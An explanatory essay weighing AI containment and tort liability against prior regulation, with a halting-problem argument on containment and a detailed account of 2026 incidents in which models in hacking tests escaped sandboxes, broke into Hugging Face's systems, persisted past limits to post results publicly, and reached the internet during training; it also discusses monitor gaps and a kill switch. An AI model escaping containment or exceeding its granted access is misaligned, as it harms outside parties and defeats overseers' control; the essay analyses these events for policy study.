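# Whether AI risks can be handled by containment and after-the-fact liability rather than prior regulation

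## The claim that isolation and liability are enough

Governments have two broad ways of dealing with a dangerous technology. Prior (*ex ante*) regulation sets public rules that apply whether or not anyone has been harmed, such as licenses, required tests, audits and reporting duties. After-the-fact (*ex post*) remedies respond to a harm that has happened. A victim sues and collects damages, a state fines the company for the harm, or a legislature writes a rule because of it. For AI, this choice mainly affects the frontier developers, the few companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose models.

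The United States relies on after-the-fact liability largely by default. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, describes prior regulation of AI models as "anemic" and expects judge-made injury law to govern them until that changes. Some people would keep this arrangement because they think developers can isolate a dangerous system, and courts and lawmakers can deal with any harm that still gets through. Isolation, or containment, means keeping an AI system from affecting the world except through channels its operators have approved. Since July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, senators, executives and law professors have argued over this view in public, often using "liability" to mean different things.

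### Seven premises

Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. Developers can contain a dangerous AI system.
2. The prospect of paying damages makes developers careful.
3. Victims can trace the harms that still occur and prove who caused them.
4. Those responsible can pay.
5. The harms are not final, so money or repair can make them good.
6. Lawmakers can correct the rules in time if the existing ones turn out badly.
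7. Rules made in advance cost more than they save.

The conclusion is that governments can do without prior regulation of AI development.

Few people defend all seven. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, probably came closest in September 2026. He told Ezra Klein of the New York Times that laboratories unable to contain their experiments should shut down, that they already faced "incredible" liability, and that the country had plenty of laws and should apply them, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut* (2026). *黄仁勋最新访谈*, a Chinese-language account of the interview by 冷眸 (2026), gives the engineering half of the case. Huang regards loss of control as a problem for verification, isolation and product liability, and points out that 80% of Nvidia's own work goes into verification. A week earlier, he had said that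 market forces could manage the risks, according to Ingham (2026) in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations*.

Even so, Huang told Klein, "I'm not against laws and regulations," in a passage quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'*. Dina (2026), in *'Don't ship the product'*, reports that he backed auditors. But in his remark about shutting the labs, Huang doesn't say who would judge whether a laboratory can contain its experiments. If the laboratory judges for itself, out of fear of lawsuits, the argument depends entirely on premise 2. If an outsider with the power to close the laboratory makes that judgment before anything has gone wrong, that is prior regulation.

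Others hold some of the premises on the list. Anthropic took up premise 2 in a 2024 letter to California lawmakers about a proposed safety law, asking for a focus "on deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement". The company has since moved toward calling for rules. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst whom Reason quoted in 2023, was closer to premise 7. He wanted governance to focus on outcomes, meaning whether AI systems perform safely and as they should, instead of the licensing scheme that two senators had proposed.

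How much the argument weakens when a premise fails depends on the harm being considered. If containment never failed, premises 2 to 6 would be unnecessary. If it can fail, the argument depends on premise 2, which in turn depends on premises 3 and 4. A developer has less reason to fear a court if it expects that no victim will identify it, or that it will go bankrupt long before it has paid in full. For a stolen database or a bank's lost day of business, premises 3 to 5 look plausible enough for the argument to hold even if containment sometimes fails. For deaths on the scale of an epidemic, ability to pay and reversibility are both in doubt, so the argument depends almost entirely on containment.

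Even if premises 1 to 6 are all true, they show only that isolation and liability are worth having. The argument needs premise 7 to conclude that we should have nothing else. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agrees with the technology investors Joe Lonsdale and David Sacks that AI companies should be held liable, but says that their attack on regulation doesn't follow from this, since commercial aviation has both liability and regulation. That seems logically right. Anyone who wants liability *instead of* regulation needs a separate argument about the drawbacks of regulation.

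### Rocks through the roof

A construction company is blasting rock with dynamite beside a row of houses. The homeowners have no contract with the company, but if a rock comes through a roof, they can sue under tort law, which covers wrongful injury outside contract. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain that tort law gives everyone a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people or their property. In the United States, judges have made most tort law case by case, and each state has its own version, which a legislature can change by statute.

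*Negligence* is the ordinary standard. The homeowner has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, perhaps by setting too large a charge, and that this failure caused the damage. Courts usually define reasonable care narrowly. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the example of a car accident. The court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people on the road. By the same reasoning, a blasting company that took every customary precaution would not be liable for negligence, even if blasting so close to houses was a bad idea.

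*Strict liability* removes that defense by making the company pay for the harm it causes, however careful it was. American law treats blasting and keeping a tiger this way, as "abnormally dangerous" activities. To decide what else belongs in this category, courts consider how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, how much the activity is worth to society, and how common it is in the community. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) argues that advanced AI belongs in the category, which is also called "ultrahazardous." Weil agrees. Van der Merwe and colleagues thought in 2024 that it conceivably could belong there, but warned that courts are reluctant to add activities to the list.

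Politicians often speak of *product liability*, which is a mixture of standards rather than a third one. It is strict in some respects, close to negligence in others, and varies from state to state. Van der Merwe and colleagues surveyed the few cases on software and found that courts most often held that software is not a product for this purpose unless it comes inside a physical one.

*Compensatory damages* are money a court awards to make up for a loss, such as the broken roof. A court can add *punitive damages* to punish or deter, but courts have traditionally reserved these for defendants who acted with malice or recklessness.

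The company earns money from the blasting while the neighbors bear part of the risk. Economists call this an *externality*, a cost that an activity puts on people who have no say in it and are not paid for it. If the company has to pay for every roof it damages, the risk becomes its own expense, and it has a reason to use smaller charges, hang up blasting mats or dig by machine.

An *injunction* is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. The neighbors might ask a judge to halt the work after the first rock leaves the site, or occasionally before. A *prior rule* would be a town ordinance that requires a permit and caps the size of the explosive charge. It applies to every blaster from the first day, and a company that ignores the cap can face a penalty even if no rock leaves the site.

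All this applies fairly directly to software. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a user who tells a released model to make money. The model then hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended. To win a negligence claim, the account holders would have to show which reasonable precaution the developer had failed to take. Strict liability would remove that requirement, but they would still have to prove that the model caused the theft.

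### What comes after harm and what comes before it

Much of the confusion in this debate arises because liability is triggered by harm, but its advocates want it mostly for its effect on conduct beforehand. Weil (2024) writes in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that "it is the expectation of liability, not the actual damage awards," that shapes what companies decide.

At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, asked why Congress should not simply let people sue AI companies. Marcus, a witness, answered that litigation can take a decade or more. Hawley replied that the threat of litigation is a powerful tool. Both were right, but they were talking about different effects of liability. Compensation through the courts can take ten years, but a credible threat of a lawsuit can change what a company does next week.

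The objection that liability comes too late is weak if it means only that lawsuits follow injuries. It is stronger when it concerns injuries that the threat of a lawsuit failed to prevent. Every suit over a serious injury is such a case, and tort law can then offer only money. Defenders of liability, in turn, must show that developers believe the threat, because otherwise it protects nobody. Huang's position is at least consistent here. According to CNA's *AI firms should not get regulatory waivers, Nvidia CEO says on podcast*, he told Klein that AI firms should get no relief from product liability or antitrust law. The article also notes that some US officials, among them Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, have said that AI firms asked for liability shields. A broad shield would remove premise 2 altogether.

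Fines are similarly easy to misclassify, because a penalty's category depends on what triggers it. A fine for skipping a required safety test follows an offense but doesn't require an injury, so it belongs with prior regulation. If the fine is for damage a system did, it belongs with the remedies that apply only after harm.

Several of the measures now on the table are mixed even by that test.

- **Compulsory insurance.** Weil would have legislatures require developers to carry liability insurance, with the amount rising with a model's dangerous capabilities. The policy pays out only after harm. But a developer that can neither find affordable cover nor raise the capital to insure itself could not deploy the system, so on the day of release the requirement works much like a license, with an insurance company deciding who gets one. Weil admits that this is "a bit of a hybrid".
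- **Court orders.** A Senate bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, would let the US attorney general and state attorneys general sue to block developers and operators of AI agents that commit a hacking offense. As described in MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, attempts and conspiracies count too, so a court could step in before anyone had lost anything.
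- **A duty to report incidents.** The duty takes effect when something goes wrong, yet it binds every developer in advance, and the incident need not have injured anyone. Regulators can use the reports to write rules and plaintiffs can use them as evidence. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, urged companies and the government to publish more about such incidents at a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026, as Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reported.

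Voluntary commitments are neither liability nor prior regulation. At the White House the day before that hearing, AI executives signed safety promises that President Trump called "morally binding". Nobody can sue a company merely for dropping such a promise, and no agency can fine it for doing so.

### Who holds which position

Weil, a law professor, would rely mainly on liability. Frontier AI imposes risks on outsiders, and the textbook answer to an externality is to make whoever creates it pay. Weil wants strict liability. He also wants punitive damages for harms that could easily have been catastrophes, because premise 4 fails for the largest harms. He would still use other instruments to fill the gaps, including perhaps some direct regulation of openly released models, so even the leading advocate of liability does not fully accept the seven-premise conclusion.

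Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung treat liability as a supplement to regulation. If forced to choose between an agency and the tort system, they would "probably" choose the agency, but they want tort law to fill the gap until regulation arrives and to back it up afterwards. In the abstract of a later article in The ALI Adviser, Ramakrishnan expresses stronger doubts, describing "fundamental pathologies" in tort liability that no development of legal doctrine will adequately cure.

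Another approach is to regulate how AI is used but not how it is developed. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, argued for this in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024), which opposed the same California bill that Anthropic's letter addressed. He urged lawmakers to regulate high-risk applications in health care, criminal justice and critical infrastructure, and to leave model development alone. He also rejected liability for the makers of general-purpose models, comparing them to the makers of word processors and calculators, and predicted that only big companies with well-funded legal teams could bear that liability. In 2026, Huang similarly told Klein that he would add rules for robo-taxis if any were missing, but he wanted liability left in force.

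In 2026, Hawley opposes regulation that the companies would write for themselves. MeriTalk reported that he answered their proposals for a role in drafting the rules and an antitrust exemption with "no, no, no", and proposed instead the principle "if you break it, you pay for it". Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported on October 1 that Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced their bill, which covers developers who fail to build reasonable safeguards against hacking and operators who run agents recklessly.

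Hawley does not rely on liability alone; another of his bills would have the Department of Energy set up a program to test advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Members of both parties have proposed liability bills. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, describes the CLAIM Act, a House bill by Lori Trahan of Massachusetts that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

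Some opponents of prior regulation also oppose liability lawsuits. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, argued in 2025 for a federal moratorium on state AI regulation, partly because he thought a patchwork of state liability rules would stifle innovation and disadvantage smaller developers. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) replied that a moratorium threatened to replace emerging accountability with a regulatory vacuum.

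## Whether dangerous AI systems can be contained

"Containment is solvable" can mean three things. The weakest claim is that a developer can isolate one system for the length of a test. A stronger claim is that a developer can keep a system isolated while people use it for real work. The strongest is that every developer will isolate every dangerous system. A well-guarded test supports only the weakest claim. For harms that nobody could pay for or undo, the argument for relying on containment and liability depends on the strongest, because a single uncontained system may be enough to cause them.

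### From one test to every developer

In the simplest kind of test, a developer runs the model on a computer in a locked room with no network connection, reads the results off a screen and turns the machine off. In practice, developers mostly use a *sandbox*, a virtual computer that limits which files, tools and network connections a model can use. Testers still have to see some output to learn anything, and a capable system might mislead the people reading it. But testers can restrict the output to very little, and they can stop the test at any time.

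Containment becomes harder as the number of runs grows. Suppose the chance that a model escapes is one in a million per run, and the runs are independent. Over a million runs, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63%. A million runs is a realistic number, since OpenAI studied millions when it looked back for bad behavior after the July 2026 incident.

Isolation during use is harder because a useful system needs access to the outside world. An assistant that handles a company's invoices has to read mail, look up accounts and send payments, and it could do damage through any of these approved permissions. The operator can cap payments at $500 and allow only known suppliers, but then somebody has to handle larger bills and new suppliers. Companies buy AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, because agents act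 without asking permission for each step. Requiring an employee to approve every step removes much of that benefit.

OpenAI gives up much of a model's isolation before any customer uses it. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, makes sandboxes the main safeguard for the research stage. When staff start using a model internally, the emphasis moves to close monitoring and to testing the model's alignment, meaning whether it pursues what its developers and users intend. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, the model can then reach more of the internet and more of the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, and OpenAI acknowledges that the risk rises.

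The claim about every developer has a different problem, which is that models can be copied. A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can't recall them or make anyone keep the model in a sandbox. Outsiders can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights, by training another model on its answers. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that such a copy can acquire the original's hacking skills without its safeguards. Defenses against this can improve a lot. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract a model's hidden reasoning, which is especially valuable for such copying, succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated safeguards. But OpenAI's defenses don't restrict a comparable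 model that someone else releases.

The weakest developer therefore matters most. Suppose ten developers have equally dangerous systems, and nine of them each have a 99% chance of containing theirs for a year, while the tenth has an 80% chance. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one system gets out is about 27%. If the nine careful developers became perfect, it would still be 20%. Bringing the tenth up to the standard of the others would cut it to under 10%. These numbers are invented, but they show why examining only the best-run laboratory can't settle whether AI can be contained.

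Restricting access to all capable AI models would also make defense harder. When Hugging Face came under attack in July, its security team first tried Anthropic's models, but their safety guardrails blocked much of the work. The team then switched to an openly available model from the Chinese company Z.ai, as Fortune (2026) reported. A developer could solve this problem by giving trusted defenders special access, as OpenAI did for Hugging Face afterwards, but someone has to arrange that access before an attack.

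### The case for ordinary engineering

The best case that control is tractable comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world about as electricity or the internet did, over decades, and they think people can control it with methods that engineers already know. Nobody has to choose between approving every action and giving up oversight. In between are many familiar techniques:

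- **Audits** check a system before deployment and at intervals afterwards.
- **Monitoring** alerts people when a system departs from expected behavior.
- **Fail-safes** put a malfunctioning system into a safe state.
- **Circuit breakers** stop it automatically when it crosses a set limit.
- **Least privilege**, a rule from computer security, gives each program only the access its task requires.
- **Formal verification** proves mathematically that a piece of code meets its specification.

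Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's capability from its power, which depends on what people let it do. They expect organizations to hand over important decisions only after a system has proved reliable on less important ones. They think commercial incentives help too, since a badly controlled system would make too many mistakes to be worth buying.

Much of this is persuasive. None of these techniques requires the operator to know a model's actual goals, and several imperfect ones can together provide good protection. If three safeguards each fail once in 100 attempts, and they fail independently, all three will fail together once in a million attempts. Nuclear plants and airliners use layered safeguards for this reason.

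Multiplying the failure rates of the three safeguards is valid only if they fail independently. If a shared weakness, such as a stolen administrator password, disables all three at once in one of every 1,000 attempts, the combined failure rate is about one in 1,000, a thousand times worse than the multiplication suggests. Engineers can estimate how often this happens with random equipment failures, but it is much harder to estimate for a system that is good at finding weaknesses and has a reason to look for them.

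Narayanan and Kapoor's case for isolation is strongest when the organization using the AI system would itself suffer from a failure. They think it would be infeasible to stop advanced AI from spreading, and they would rather prepare society to withstand its misuse. They don't claim that every developer will isolate every dangerous model. Their argument supports premise 1 by giving good reasons to think that a careful operator can control a particular system, but it doesn't show that careless operators will do so.

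### What the halting problem rules out

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Manuel Alfonseca, Manuel Cebrian, Antonio Fernández Anta and colleagues argue mathematically that containment is impossible. They imagine a control program that inspects an AI program before it runs and blocks it if it would harm people. The control program uses a test, Harm(R, D), where R is the AI program and D is its input, which could be as complex as a description of the whole world. The test must always finish and give the right answer for every program and input.

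Their proof builds on the *halting problem*, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no general procedure can answer it. In modern terms, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Suppose someone has written a perfect test, Halts(T, I), which reports whether program T stops when it runs on input I.
2. Use it to write a program called Contrary. Given the code of any program, Contrary asks Halts whether that program stops when it runs on its own code. If the answer is yes, Contrary loops forever. If the answer is no, Contrary stops.
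3. Run Contrary on its own code. If Halts predicts that it will stop, it loops forever. If Halts predicts that it will loop, it stops.
4. Halts is wrong either way, so a perfect test cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues then show that a perfect harm test would give us a perfect halting test:

1. Suppose Harm(R, D) exists.
2. Take any program T and input I, and write a new program that simulates T running on I. The simulation affects nothing outside itself. If it ever finishes, the new program does something harmful.
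3. The new program therefore causes harm exactly when T stops on I.
4. Apply Harm to the new program. The answer reveals whether T stops.
5. This works for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Since nothing can do that, Harm cannot exist.

The reduction is valid, but its conclusion is narrower than the paper's title. It shows that no single test can be right about all programs, but leaves open whether someone can check a particular program. Similarly, the halting problem has no general solution, but people can still see that a program that prints the date and quits will halt.

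It also applies only to a test that must never err in either direction. A checker that blocked every program it couldn't prove safe would never let a harmful one through, though it would block many harmless ones. Programmers already use tools of this kind, such as compilers that reject any code whose types they can't verify, including some that would have run correctly.

Real computers differ from Turing's idealized ones too, because their memory is finite. A machine with *n* bits of memory has 2^*n* possible states, so without outside input it must either stop or repeat itself within that many steps. In principle, an operator could run a program for that long to see whether it halts, but this is impractical because even 1,000 bits allow about 10^301 states. A time limit is more practical. If the operator cuts off every program after an hour, every program halts, and the remaining question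 is what a program can do in that hour.

Isolation doesn't depend on predicting what a program will do. A computer in a locked room with no network connection stays there either way. Alfonseca and colleagues rule out a perfect method of inspecting programs, but they don't rule out effective isolation.

The result still matters for isolating a system while it is in use. An agent that can write and run new programs will produce some that no checker can correctly classify, so its operator has to block useful work or accept some risk. This makes containment harder, but far from impossible. We can't tell from the theorem or the list of engineering techniques how well frontier developers contain their models in practice, but events in the summer of 2026 gave some evidence.

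### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, could hack. It had put the models in sandboxes and switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The models escaped the sandboxes, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's live systems. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage.

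OpenAI's models were looking for answers to a test of 898 tasks. They had never solved 198 of those tasks, and the unsolved tasks account for much of the activity. The break-in did not improve the models' scores, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

Early reports disagreed about how long the attack lasted and who discovered it, partly because neither company had yet given its exact date, as Fortune (2026) noted on July 24. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its own security team had discovered the unusual activity and that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the attack on its own systems. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), which draws on Reuters and other agencies, confirms that OpenAI disclosed the attack on July 21. OpenAI's blog post and technical report of August 26 settle the order of events.

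| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent reach the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to a hacking test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI takes a compromised internal service offline |
| July 7 | Hacking tests resume |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
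| July 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's live systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publicly discloses an attack by an unidentified AI agent |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its models to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly discloses its role |

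Hugging Face noticed the attack first. OpenAI found the cause nine days after the compromise began and four days after Hugging Face announced it. In between, OpenAI was asking Hugging Face about an attack that OpenAI's own models had carried out. The compromise of Hugging Face's live systems lasted about three days, but there had been signs of trouble inside OpenAI since the unauthorized internet access in late May, nearly eight weeks before the discovery on July 20.

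The agents caused limited damage. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained internal credentials and a limited amount of internal data. They copied some private test data into a public dataset. They also used four accounts on four other online services, and on July 19 they gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products. Legal responsibility for the damage depends on proof of fault and causation.

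Other companies have had similar problems. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorized access to three organizations, according to a headline in Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety*. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that this happened during evaluations, as OpenAI's incident did. In early August Meta disclosed that a model under development had hacked an outside system, and attributed this to a mistake by an independent testing company. A news story posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), describes the three companies' disclosures as a wave of incidents.

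Some cases took much longer to surface. On June 18, an OpenAI agent looking for information on public spending on medicines gained unauthorized access to an Australian health services portal and opened public and private files. OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on August 11, in a review of its models' past activity, and told the Australian government on September 10, after another 30 days. The Australian authorities said that the agent had not accessed anyone's personal data. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports these dates and adds that OpenAI has notified dozens of outside organizations about agents that bypassed security controls or had other unwanted effects on their systems.

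These events count against even the modest claim, at least as a description of what developers were doing in mid-2026. A leading company failed to isolate its models in a test of their hacking ability, the kind of test where isolation matters most. The events also show a gap in Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had given the models any power over Hugging Face, yet the models were good enough at hacking to take it. The distinction still seems sound for most capabilities, but skill at breaking into computers is partly skill at gaining power that nobody granted.

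### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped the hacking test and began shutting down the research model and related models. By July 23 staff had reported all of them shut down, but on July 29 they found one version still running. OpenAI also paused workloads in its research clusters that let frontier models run code or use internet-connected tools, and reviewed each one before allowing it to resume. It says the cost and delay to its research were great.

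In August OpenAI announced tighter monitoring. Automated tools read the reasoning that models write out as they work, and are supposed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they must pause the run, Fortune (2026) reported. The same article notes that this approach is weakened by a finding from researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what drives its behavior. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to reduce it. eWeek puts the extra computing cost during development at 20%.

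Isolation failed again on September 20, when a model in training that should have had no access to the live internet reached a public chatbot and sent it questions. OpenAI's safety case, its written argument that the training run was safe, had assumed that the model could not get online and that monitors would catch any attempt that succeeded, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The monitors caught this attempt about 15 minutes after the model made contact, and a human reviewer was looking at it three minutes later. But the run didn't stop automatically as it should have, staff were confused about whether to stop it, and it continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI later found earlier cases that its monitors had rated as less serious than they should have.

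No outsider seems to have been harmed in this incident, but OpenAI responded much more strongly than in June, when it had let the run continue. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. 金融界's *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded that, given the current state of alignment and monitoring, the most responsible course is to train frontier models without live internet access. Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) reports that the company had announced this policy on October 23.

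OpenAI also built a system for stopping models quickly, which it describes in *Control Room*. Every research job has its own identification number, and the software that runs the model has to check with Control Room before it produces more output. If someone has ordered the job to stop, Control Room blocks further output, whether or not the model or the program using it cooperates. Output also stops if Control Room breaks down, which is the kind of fail-safe that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

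A halt order takes effect within 35 seconds. The delay exists because the system stores permissions briefly to handle the volume of requests, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. But the 35 seconds begin when somebody decides to stop the job. Under the August rules, up to 30 minutes can pass between detection and the alert, and up to 30 more while staff check for a false alarm. The rules therefore allow a job to run for up to an hour and 35 seconds after the monitors detect a problem. In September, the monitors needed 15 minutes and the people needed two and a half hours. Control Room speeds up the shutdown itself, and the clearer rules are supposed to get people to order it sooner.

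### Faults that engineers can fix

One natural reply is that all of this was ordinary bad engineering. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the models in OpenAI's sandbox had access to a connection that was entirely unnecessary. On this view, the July incident is evidence about one badly designed sandbox, and developers will fix the faults as they did with early aircraft and web browsers. Huang's position that loss of control is a matter of verification and isolation fits this view well.

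Several facts support this reply and make it hard to conclude that containment is hopeless. OpenAI had not applied its best existing safeguards to the test. When it later tried the instructions and software that surround its public products, they reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by more than a factor of 100. It also estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. The delay between the first warning signs and an effective response also fell from weeks in the spring to under three hours in September.

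Still, one reason to doubt that AI containment will improve the way aircraft did is that the models being contained keep changing. OpenAI described an earlier case in which a model had been told to post its results only inside the company. Older models had given up when the sandbox stopped them from publishing elsewhere, but the newer model kept trying, found a weakness after about an hour, and posted its results on a public website. A sandbox that has held every model so far may therefore fail to hold a more persistent one.

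Customers also want models to be persistent. OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September because it "didn't quite meet the bar," according to its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that the company had to balance this against unauthorized behavior. Developers will keep making models that don't give up easily, so they can't expect the pressure on containment to fall.

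The headings of OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* show that after OpenAI strengthened the environment, it had its strongest models attack the boundaries, and they still found ways through. Such testing is a good way to find faults before they matter, but the results are also a reason to think that more remain. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* concedes that safety arguments for AI are difficult to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behavior emerges at each level of capability.

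Several of the failures were also human. A team saw unauthorized internet access in May, but the people who led the response in July didn't understand its significance. In June, staff traced an alert to the right test and let the test continue. According to a Financial Times report that The Stack quotes, someone had warned OpenAI that its approach to training could lead to an incident of this kind. Containment depends on how well staff respond when a sandbox leaks, and although better procedures can help, organizations in a hurry tend to repeat such mistakes.

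The reply about ordinary faults therefore seems right about the causes but too optimistic about what follows. Aviation became safe partly because investigators could study each crash while the rest of the world carried on. The same method can work for AI as long as the failures resemble July's, which left stolen files, a frightened victim and a long technical report. It can't work for a failure so bad that nobody can apply the lesson afterward. July's damage was limited largely because the models were seeking test answers and Hugging Face's defenders stopped them, and the sandbox did nothing to limit it.

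One company's repairs also don't reach its competitors. OpenAI expects that many other models, including openly available ones, will soon match the capabilities its own models showed in July, and Control Room can't stop a model that runs on someone else's computers. OpenAI has since signed agreements with four outside evaluators, but these cover OpenAI's own systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the agreements as a response to political pressure. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, cites the July incident as a reason for stronger standards across the industry and asks governments to require developers to secure the systems they control. OpenAI, which has the most detailed experience of a containment failure, evidently doesn't expect every other developer to contain its models voluntarily.

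## How the threat of paying damages is meant to prevent harm

If some developers won't contain their models voluntarily, they need another reason to do so. In the argument for relying on containment and liability, that reason is the prospect of paying damages (premise 2). Economists have a simple model of how this deterrent works and when it fails.

### What a fully liable developer would pay for

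Suppose a developer spends *x* dollars a year on care, such as stronger sandboxes or more people watching the monitors. The chance of an accident during the year is *p*(*x*), which falls as spending rises, though each extra dollar achieves a little less than the last. An accident costs other people *H* dollars. On average, the year therefore costs society

*x* + *p*(*x*)*H*

and the best level of care is the one that makes this total as small as possible. At that level, one more dollar of care prevents just one dollar of expected harm. Any further spending costs more than it saves, so the model doesn't aim for zero risk.

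A developer that never pays for accidents bears only the cost of its precautions, *x*, so it has no reason to protect outsiders except concern for its reputation. If courts make it pay for the harm, *H*, after every accident, its average cost becomes *x* + *p*(*x*)*H*, where *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident. This equals the cost to society, so the developer chooses the best level of care for everyone when it minimizes its own cost.

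For example, suppose an accident would cost $10 billion and has a 1% chance of happening each year. Round-the-clock monitoring would cost the developer $30 million a year and cut the chance to 0.5%. Its expected damages would fall from $100 million a year to $50 million, so a fully liable developer would buy the monitoring. Now suppose a separate test network would cost another $40 million a year and halve the remaining risk. That would save only $25 million a year in expected damages, so the developer would decline, which is the right decision in this model.

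This reasoning assumes strict liability, but *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) explains that a negligence rule can lead to the same level of care. Suppose the court defines reasonable care as buying the monitoring but not the network. A developer with monitoring spends $30 million a year and owes nothing if an accident happens anyway. Without monitoring, it faces $100 million a year in expected damages, so it buys the monitoring. Under negligence, however, the court has to work out which precautions were worth their cost, whereas under strict liability it only has to establish what the accident cost and who caused it.

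The two standards differ more in how they affect the amount of risky activity. Even with monitoring, the developer imposes $50 million a year of expected harm on other people. Suppose the project earns it $60 million a year before safety costs and benefits nobody else. Under negligence, the developer pays for monitoring, keeps the other $30 million and goes ahead, although society as a whole is expected to lose $20 million a year. Under strict liability, the developer would also pay for the harm and lose $20 million a year, so it drops the project. Weil makes the same point about driving in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024): a driver who has to pay for any harm will drive carefully and also skip unnecessary trips.

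Weil thinks this matters a lot for AI, because a model may develop dangerous behavior that no known precaution would have prevented. In that case, the important decision is whether to build or release the model at all. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be negligent. Pennsylvania's highest court ruled similarly on drugs in 2014, holding that a company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer, sued over a model's misaligned behavior, had argued that nobody could have predicted or prevented it. The developers argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions.

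That weakens Weil's claim, but the early lawsuits mostly concern chatbots that allegedly harmed vulnerable users. Asking a jury whether a company should have trained a frontier model at all would be a much bigger step.

### Who should control the risk

Courts don't make every injurer pay in full, and regulators make mistakes. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four factors that determine whether liability or regulation is better at controlling a risk: whether private parties or the authorities know more about it, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer would face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

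One argument for liability is that developers know more than regulators about most aspects of their systems. A developer has its models, its test results and the staff who built both, while an agency would have to hire people who could understand them. An agency also has to decide which precautions to require, and a company that only has to follow its rules has little reason to do more. A liable developer can use any precaution that works, including ones that no regulator has thought of. Weil suggests that these might include changes to a system's basic design, or more research into how its internal workings produce its behavior.

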